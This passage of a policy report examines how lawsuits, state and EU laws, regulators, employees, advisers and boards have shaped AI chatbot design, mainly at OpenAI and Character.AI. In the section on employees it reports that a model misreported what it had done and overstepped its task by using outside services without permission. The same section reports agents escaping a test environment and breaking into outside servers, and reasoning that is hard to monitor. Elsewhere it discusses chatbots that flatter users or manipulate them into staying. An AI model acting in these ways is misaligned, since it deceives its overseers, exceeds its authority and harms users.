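- In September 2025 it began to switch some sensitive conversations to a more cautious model.
- On 29 September it launched parental controls. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory or voice, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to accept the link and can later break it, though the parent is then notified.
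- In January 2026 it introduced age prediction, which estimates from someone's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter rules. Adults whom it gets wrong can prove their age.
- In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

The Raines had asked for parental controls and age checks, and OpenAI shipped a form of both within five months, long before any verdict, so suing probably achieved something. But both measures only determine which users get extra protection, and don't change how much the chatbot flatters an adult, which was also part of the complaint.

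In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission. The point about earlier suicidal thoughts is the serious one, because it bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death. The argument about the terms is much weaker, because makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that a teenager will confide in its chatbot without asking a parent.

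That month seven more people or families sued OpenAI in California, and six of the cases concerned adults. Four of the seven were about suicides, and the other three were about delusions or other psychological harm.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It brought ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and sought up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state's *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) begins with material from OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." Florida uses this feature, which OpenAI introduced to protect teenagers, as evidence that the company misled their parents.

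The complaint does criticise ChatGPT's design. Florida objects that the chatbot's memory is on by default and alleges that this feature draws people "further and further into engagement" by building on what they have disclosed. Florida is suing Altman as well as OpenAI because it alleges that he personally chose which features to release. EPIC, an advocacy group that wants the law to treat chatbots as products, reports that Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI collecting minors' data without notice.

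The penalties could be large. Florida says that tens of thousands of its ChatGPT users are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. A court might count differently, and other states could seek the same penalties.

On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in a coordinated action. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) lists them as those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers. The Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of deception in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

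Texas followed on 23 October with a suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman under a consumer protection law and a state law about children online. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), Texas alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions" to win users' trust and keep them engaged. The state is seeking a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Texas Tribune's request for comment.

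Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. This is a reason to examine the remedy closely, though it doesn't make the allegations false. An order that kept teenagers off ChatGPT alone would send some of them to Grok.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the case has little to do with engagement. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, accused the company of failing to keep its models secure and putting public safety at risk.

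Most of the states base their cases at least partly on deception, which is easier to prove than a design defect. They can compare an advertisement with the product and needn't show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But OpenAI could respond to a finding of deception by changing the advertisement without changing the product. New Mexico's first verdict against Meta had the same limit. Florida's claims of negligence and strict liability are more likely to lead to design changes, as are requests like Texas's for outside reviews.

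### Who got the changes

| Change after the first suits | Date | Who it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: notice after an hour of use | October 2024 | Everyone |
| Character.AI: separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Under-18s |
| ChatGPT: more cautious model for sensitive conversations | September 2025 | Everyone |
| ChatGPT: parental controls | September 2025 | Teenagers with linked accounts |
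| Character.AI: end of open-ended chat | From October 2025 | Under-18s |
| ChatGPT: age prediction | January 2026 | Accounts that seem to belong to under-18s |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Teenagers |

The strongest measures applied to minors, even though many of the people suing OpenAI were adults or their families. Hand's formula may explain this. Juries feel most strongly about children, so L is high, and few teenagers pay for a subscription, so B is low. Developers can also restrict children without much complaint about paternalism, whereas adults' complaints about losing GPT-4o led OpenAI to bring it back.

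Sorting users by age can even lead a company to loosen restrictions for adults. Once it believes it can identify the users most likely to win a lawsuit, it has less reason to be careful with the others. In October 2025, weeks after launching parental controls, OpenAI told adults that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

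## Do laws and regulators change how AI products are designed?

A law can bind every competitor in advance, whereas a lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt and binds only the companies in court. How far a law changes a product depends on what it requires. The mildest laws only make companies give users certain information. Others require or forbid particular features, limit who may use a product, ban it, or impose a general duty and let companies work out how to meet it.

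The US Congress has passed no law on chatbot design, so states have taken the lead. By July 2026, 12 of them had some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### Notices and protocols

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect the following January. Companies had to disclose that a chatbot wasn't human wherever a reasonable person might think it was. They also had to publish a protocol for keeping suicidal content out of conversations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reported that companies who knew a user was a minor had to limit sexually explicit material and give extra notices, including a reminder every three hours to take a break.

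A company can do most of this without changing its model. A clear and prominent notice satisfies the first duty, but it probably does little about flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery swayed participants just as much when they thought it came from an AI. The protocol matters more, because a chatbot may not operate without one, but the company writes it and the law sets no minimum for how often it must work.

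### Features that California and New York restrict

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reprints, he objected that the bill might "effectively ban" young people's use of the technology, and he promised another bill the next year. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a different kind of law on 28 October.

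The table compares the two, using the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

| Rules for under-18s | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 July 2027 for most duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Memory | Off by default, with some leeway from age 16 | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours before |
| Time limits | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | None |
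| Push notifications | Off by default | No specific rule |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Feelings | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Nothing suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release, and outside audits of larger companies | None required |
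| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |

Both laws restrict what the chatbot says, and California's also regulates the settings and controls around it. The behaviour it restricts includes discouraging breaks, suggesting the child needs to come back often, expressing romantic interest, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Companion apps have used several of these tactics to keep people talking.

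Time limits and notifications are easy to change, but only a parent with a linked account can loosen California's defaults. The limits apply separately to each company, so a teenager who has used up two hours on one chatbot can switch to another company's. Character.AI reported that its active users average two hours, so the limit should affect many companion users, while most people who ask for homework help should never reach it.

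California also bars dark patterns in the controls and reminders that the law requires. OpenAI's 2025 break reminder, with its faint exit option, might well violate that rule if the company showed it to children.

Flattery is harder to regulate because it comes from training, so a company can't simply switch it off. California requires reasonable measures, so a company that trains and tests its chatbot properly has a defence when an occasional flattering reply gets through, but New York's wording covers a flattering output "at any point" in an interaction. Suppose 100,000 minors in New York each receive 20 replies a day, and one reply in 1,000 is flattering. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million a day. The court might instead count the design feature as a single violation, but a company can't safely assume that.

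New York's definitions add to the uncertainty. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, said that several categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old that an essay is well argued could be flattering the student or giving an accurate assessment. New York's attorney general can write more detailed rules, and California's test of whether praise is "disproportionate to the context" would be a sensible starting point.

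A company could respond to either law by building a separate mode for minors, as OpenAI and Character.AI had already done, and leaving the adult model unchanged. California's risk assessment might affect development more, because a company must complete one before it releases a new chatbot or a major update. The company must summarise its tests for each kind of harm, explain why if it used only public benchmarks, and reduce the risks it finds. OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released HH in April 2025. This law would have required it to consider psychological harm to children, but only severe and foreseeable harm, which everyday flattery may not cause.

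California's timetable seems to leave a six-month gap in some protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra duties toward users known to be minors, and the deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacement duties begin six months later. Companies are unlikely to remove their safeguards in the meantime, but the law would not require several of them.

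China has proposed rules that also protect adults. In December 2025 its internet regulator published a draft on humanlike AI services that would bar developers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to send people a reminder after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence and step in when they found them. A companion service would also have to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. A chatbot that role-plays grabbing the user's arm would break that last rule, and testers could check compliance by saying goodbye a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. A drawback of watching for dependence is that the company has to analyse people's emotions.

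### Who may use a chatbot

The cheapest way to comply with Adam's Law may be to exclude children. A company that excludes them still has to determine users' ages and publish its method, but it avoids the rules on memory, flattery and time limits, as well as the risk assessment and audit. Character.AI had already excluded children after the first lawsuits. Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill because it might have shut children out, but SB 1119 also gives companies a reason to exclude them.

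New York's law could affect adults, because a company may provide the prohibited features only to users it has verified are adults, and it can't rely on their word that they are over 18. An adult New Yorker who refuses an age check should therefore get the version for minors. The law covers general assistants as well as companions, so the woman who quarrelled with her sister might get franker advice, but only until she proved her age. Customer service bots and narrow research or technical tools are exempt.

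These laws reduce privacy mainly through age checks. Even an accurate method wrongly flags many adults when most users are adults. Suppose 5 per cent of a million users are under 18, and a system estimates age correctly 95 per cent of the time for both groups. It will correctly flag 47,500 minors and wrongly flag 47,500 adults, who must then send a selfie or an identity document, or accept the restricted version. Some people will accept the restrictions rather than give proof of identity to a company that holds their private conversations.

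Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents would set it once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. The flag would reveal only that the user was a child. California has adopted a similar system, in which chatbot companies must use an age bracket supplied by the device's operating system or app store. Its version doesn't depend on parents opting in, but either system can fail when a child borrows an adult's tablet or someone enters the wrong age. New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information immediately after the check. These conditions considerably reduce the loss of privacy, if companies obey them.

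### Bans on products and techniques

A ban on a product is harder to satisfy with a cosmetic change. In September 2026, California passed a four-year ban on toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. A toy company can comply only by leaving out the chatbot or selling to an older age group.

Bans on a technique are more open to interpretation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate provision covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

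The ban applies if distorting behaviour is the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't always need evidence that somebody planned it. But the harm must be significant, which excludes most of what makes a chatbot hard to leave. A companion chatbot that uses a hint to keep someone talking for another minute has manipulated them, but losing a minute isn't significant harm. The woman's quarrel with her sister would also be a difficult case. The regulator would have to show that the chatbot's agreement was a manipulative technique, that it caused the estrangement or was likely to, and that the estrangement was significant harm. A company can probably comply by avoiding the most predatory behaviour while still training on user approval.

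### Replika and the Italian regulator

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that the app had no real age check, gave children sexually inappropriate replies and could endanger emotionally fragile people.

Within days Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play in every country, with adults as well as children. Some users who had treated their chatbots as romantic partners for years described the change as a bereavement. Moderators of a users' forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March Luka restored the old version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

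The timing suggests that the order contributed, but Luka went much further than Italy required by ending erotic chat worldwide. Italy had no power over what the app said to adults in the United States. After customers complained, Luka restored some of the feature for them. Removing it also did not verify users' ages, and in 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

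Under a compromise like Luka's, a company that decides a feature fosters dependence can withhold it from new customers without suddenly taking it away from people who already depend on it. The drawback is that the people most at risk keep the riskier product.

### Grok and sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in public. The responses from governments and the company overlapped:

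- On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. People could still use them for free in the separate Grok app.
- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day.
- On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X.
- On 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation. X said that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid, and that it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.
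- On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act.

The first change made users pay to create the abusive images but did little to prevent them. The second changed the design of the product itself and came within about two weeks of the first wave of images, but it didn't fully work. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new restrictions still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, including when they told the chatbot that the person in the photograph had not consented. Indonesia and Malaysia nevertheless restored access within about a month, after the company promised further safeguards.

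Several governments could act quickly on Grok because anyone could see the images and few people would defend them. Flattery and dependence develop in private conversations that users often enjoy, so they are unlikely to cause the same public anger or give regulators such clear evidence.

The EU then banned this use of AI by amending the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). It covers AI systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, produce realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or of the person engaged in sexual activity. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A general image generator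 can comply by adding adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The wording on intimate parts may not cover every bikini picture that Grok produced in January.

A site that exists only to undress people in photographs cannot be redesigned to comply with the EU's ban. Nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But a fine of 7 per cent of turnover is a much greater threat to a company with offices and customers in Europe than to an anonymous site that does not intend to pay, so the ban will probably change mainstream products first.

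### A duty of care or a duty of loyalty

Lawmakers can't list every harmful feature, because developers can invent new ones faster than legislatures can pass laws. A general duty avoids this problem by requiring companies to find and fix the harms themselves.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, which would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards that get in the way of growth, and that teenagers may move to whichever chatbot has the fewest safeguards. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message people first to "improve re-engagement and user retention."

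Negligence law already imposes a duty of care in many situations, so the proposal's main advantage is that it allows earlier action. A family normally has to wait for an injury and then prove what caused it, whereas a regulator could act against a company that had skipped its tests. The weakness is that "reasonable" often comes to mean what the rest of the industry does. If every company runs the same undemanding test, each can cite the others as evidence that it took care.

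A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that a duty of care does not. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe users the obligations of a fiduciary, someone the law expects to act in another person's interest. Lange starts from three features of the relationship: developers control things that matter greatly to users' welfare, users can't check or resist the developers' choices, and users come to rely on the developer over time. These features alone don't make someone a fiduciary, since an employer has similar power over staff. Lange argues that developers become fiduciaries because they design assistants to appear attentive and concerned for the user, which invites users to rely on the developer's judgment. On this view, the company has undertaken to act for the user even if its terms of service deny it.

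Lange derives four duties from this: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. All four apply once a product crosses the threshold, but they are stricter for a companion than for a productivity tool. A general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would normally qualify. A model that people download and run themselves might not, because no developer retains control over it.

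Under Lange's account, a developer can breach its duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. When the companion chatbot hints at one more thing as its user says goodbye, the user loses only about 80 seconds, so a duty of care may not apply, but the developer has used its control over the conversation for its own gain. Developers also face a conflict of loyalty whenever retention or satisfaction scores shape what they optimise. Fiduciary law offers three responses: eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. OpenAI would presumably eliminate the conflict in its A/B tests by leaving return rates out of release decisions, and might neutralise it by giving the final say to people with no growth target.

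In 2019, the American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier version of this idea. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, so they can't put users first when the two groups' interests conflict. This is a serious problem for a duty that companies adopt voluntarily, but a weaker objection to a statute, because directors have to pursue profit within the law and a statute could state that users come first. The duty is also owed only to the user, so the woman's sister would have no claim to a franker chatbot, and a statute wouldn't remove that limit so easily.

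Ambrose expects little from general duties and criticises proposals that rely on "nebulous definitions" of harm. Ambrose recommends parental controls, digital literacy, disclosure of paid content, clear standards for professional services such as therapy, and specific safeguards for conversations about suicide, and advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits, ban targeted advertising or "scapegoat sycophancy". Parental controls allow for differences between families and help children whose parents use them. Dismissing sycophancy is harder to justify after experiments in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise. The participants were adults, so parental controls would not help them.

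A law could combine the two approaches. California's already requires parental controls and other specific safeguards, along with a broad risk assessment that resembles a duty of care. A duty of loyalty would probably work best with a few concrete rules, such as a ban on obstructing users who want to leave, which would give developers and courts some clear cases to reason from.

### Free speech and the cost to small companies

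New York's law is the more vulnerable of the two to a First Amendment challenge because it restricts outputs framed as a chatbot's opinions or emotional appeals. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that California could not ban the sale of violent video games to children, because games are protected speech and children have a right to receive it. Judge Conway's preliminary ruling in the Character.AI case did not settle whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. If they do, a rule against flattery needs a strong justification. Limits on notifications, session length and memory are safer from such a challenge because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. Both laws provide that if a court strikes down one rule, the others remain in force.

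The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objected that another California law, on addictive social media, would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The same concern applies to chatbots if companies respond to Adam's Law by excluding teenagers.

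OpenAI's support for Adam's Law is consistent with the argument about competition. OpenAI already had age prediction and parental controls when it backed the law, so the law would require rivals to bear costs that OpenAI had largely paid. Smaller firms see this as a disadvantage. According to a California Assembly analysis of a companion bill, the American Innovators Network, an industry group, considered the bill's costs disproportionate for start-ups. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million a year, but 10 per cent at one earning $10 million.

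California exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, while larger ones have until 2029 to complete their first. The exemption protects competition, but it covers much of the AI companion industry. Character.AI, whose chatbot featured in the first lawsuits, would not have needed an audit, because even its best month equates to only about $64 million a year. Revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot can do. An exemption based on the number of children who use the chatbot would have been better targeted, though a popular start-up might then struggle to pay for the audit.

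### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, also directs officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws and to draft a federal law that would override those laws.

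The order said that draft legislation should not override child safety laws, but this exemption doesn't stop the task force from suing over such laws. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, went further, telling Trump that the administration would not push back on state laws about children's safety, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reported. This gives states another reason to focus their laws on children, since a law protecting adults from flattery would have neither the exemption nor the assurance.

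An executive order can't repeal state AI laws, and states kept passing them. Congress could override those laws, and it considered several proposals to do so in 2026. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety and age verification laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Free speech groups objected. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

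The Senate draft would give every state some protection, including the many that have no chatbot law. But if its override covered the laws in California and New York, it could replace precise rules on memory, notifications and flattery with a general duty that courts might take years to define. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum and letting states add to it, though companies that want a single national rule would object.

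Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the variation between states to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. The new Congress meets in January 2027, the same month New York's law takes effect.

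## Can employees, boards, investors and app stores move a developer?

A chatbot law takes months or years to pass, but some people and companies can stop a feature before the public sees it. Engineers can refuse to build it, or they can tell a reporter about it. Directors can overrule the chief executive, investors can withhold money, and Apple can keep an app out of its store. They act for their own reasons, which only sometimes match what is good for users.

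### Employees

AI companies depend on a small number of people who could easily find work elsewhere, which gives those employees power over the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days. The employees used their power to protect the chief executive, and many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees whose wealth depends on the company's growth can still object to a product, but few will put the company at risk over their objection.

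Employees also know which metrics managers watch. Most of what the public knows about "Code Orange" and the flattering GPT-4o update came from current and former staff who spoke to reporters.

In September 2026, objections from inside OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best model that was planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also used outside services and went beyond its task without asking permission. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised these findings from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would hold the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off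 on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The researchers raised these concerns at a time when releasing a model that overstepped its instructions would have been embarrassing for OpenAI. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and technology executives were due at the White House the next day.

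The Model Behavior team had none of these advantages when managers overruled its doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025. The type of fault also matters. OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to the researchers, because businesses will complain if an agent lies about its work. But an employee who objects to flattery is asking the company to give up something users like.

Even serious concerns don't always prevent a release. OpenAI paused parts of its work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra in August, then released the model on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability and described stronger protections against misuse. Gonzales's *GPT-6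 Astra* (2026) reports that the company also admitted the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. Staff who object may therefore get a delay and better safeguards rather than a cancellation. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI relatively little, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

### Three dismissals

Within days of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what information was involved.

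Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

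Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company needs to protect its secrets, and someone can care about safety and still break a confidentiality rule. But the researchers also complained that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could be true on either account, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably hold back even criticism that the rules permit.

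The law only partly protects staff who report concerns. Since January 2026, California has protected employees at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This doesn't cover reports of smaller harms, such as a chatbot making people a little less willing to apologise. A separate California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Once Adam's Law takes full effect in July 2027, such breaches will include a company ignoring its duties to children, but still not a chatbot flattering adults.

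### The advisers and the plan for erotic chat

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He hadn't told OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Critics objected immediately, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

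OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on the same day as Altman's announcement. The council's eight researchers were to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025), but they could not block a product.

All eight members warned against OpenAI's plan for an adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some people to become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would almost certainly get access. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", but the company carried on with the plan.

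At one point OpenAI's age prediction mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied to the warning about minors that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof.

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, also opposed the plan, and the company dismissed her in January 2026. Landymore reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Here too, the public evidence is not enough to establish why she was dismissed.

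OpenAI missed the December date and then postponed the launch again in March, when it told reporters that it had "higher priority" work, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) set out what had gone wrong:

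- Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual material and found it hard to reverse this safely. When they trained on sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- Some employees couldn't reconcile the project with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
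- OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had just listed them for investors among the main risks to its business.

The Next Web suspects that the investors' objection was decisive. That is plausible, because OpenAI had continued despite the council's unanimous warning, but the outlet's article doesn't establish it. OpenAI was also cutting other side projects, and closed its video app Sora the same week. It publicly said the reason was that it wanted long-term research into explicit conversations and emotional attachment, which is close to what the council had worried about.

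As of September 2026, OpenAI's announced plan had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic material, but the company had not formally cancelled the idea, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The advice may have had an effect even though OpenAI could ignore it. A lawyer for an injured user has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a unanimous warning from the company's own experts would be excellent evidence. A written warning that is likely to be disclosed therefore makes a dangerous launch more expensive, which gives companies a reason either to listen to their advisers or to stop consulting them. Erotic chat was also easy to give up, because ChatGPT had grown to hundreds of millions of users without it. The same eight people would have had a much harder time persuading OpenAI to remove ChatGPT's memory or warm manner.

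### Boards and company form

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Such a company must name a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, and report to shareholders on their progress at least every two years.

This partly answers Khan and Pozen's objection about directors' loyalty to shareholders, because directors of a public benefit corporation may accept lower profits to make a chatbot less flattering. But the law doesn't specify how much weight they must give each interest, and a court will normally accept any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. A board that balanced the interests and chose the flattering model would probably be legally protected too.

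Users cannot enforce the balance either. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2 per cent is about $17 billion. Going public would lower the threshold to $2 million and make a lawsuit far easier to bring.

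OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a body meant to keep the company to its mission. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose powers the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in its October 2026 filing to go public, according to Fortune.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
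|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | About 26 per cent of the company in October 2025 | Trustees may not directly hold company stock |
| Choice of directors | Appoints all of them and can remove them | Elects a majority |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | Acts through the directors it elects |
| Main limit | Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at the start | One share, held through the co-founders' company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else |

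On paper, the foundation has the more useful power over design. Its safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Much depends on whether a model's flattery and users' dependence on it count as safety questions. If they don't, the directors balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

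No public evidence traces a product decision to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. Reports on GPT-6.1 Astra credit OpenAI's researchers and Jain. Anthropic announced its refusal of advertising in a company statement that did not mention the trust.

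Choosing directors is a clumsy way to influence design, because a trustee can't sensibly replace a board over a chatbot that pressures users to stay when they try to leave. OpenAI's board used its strongest power once, when it fired Sam Altman, and employees got the decision reversed within a week. A body like the foundation or the trust could do more for users if it chose a few tests itself, such as one for sycophancy, and received the results before each release.

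### Investors

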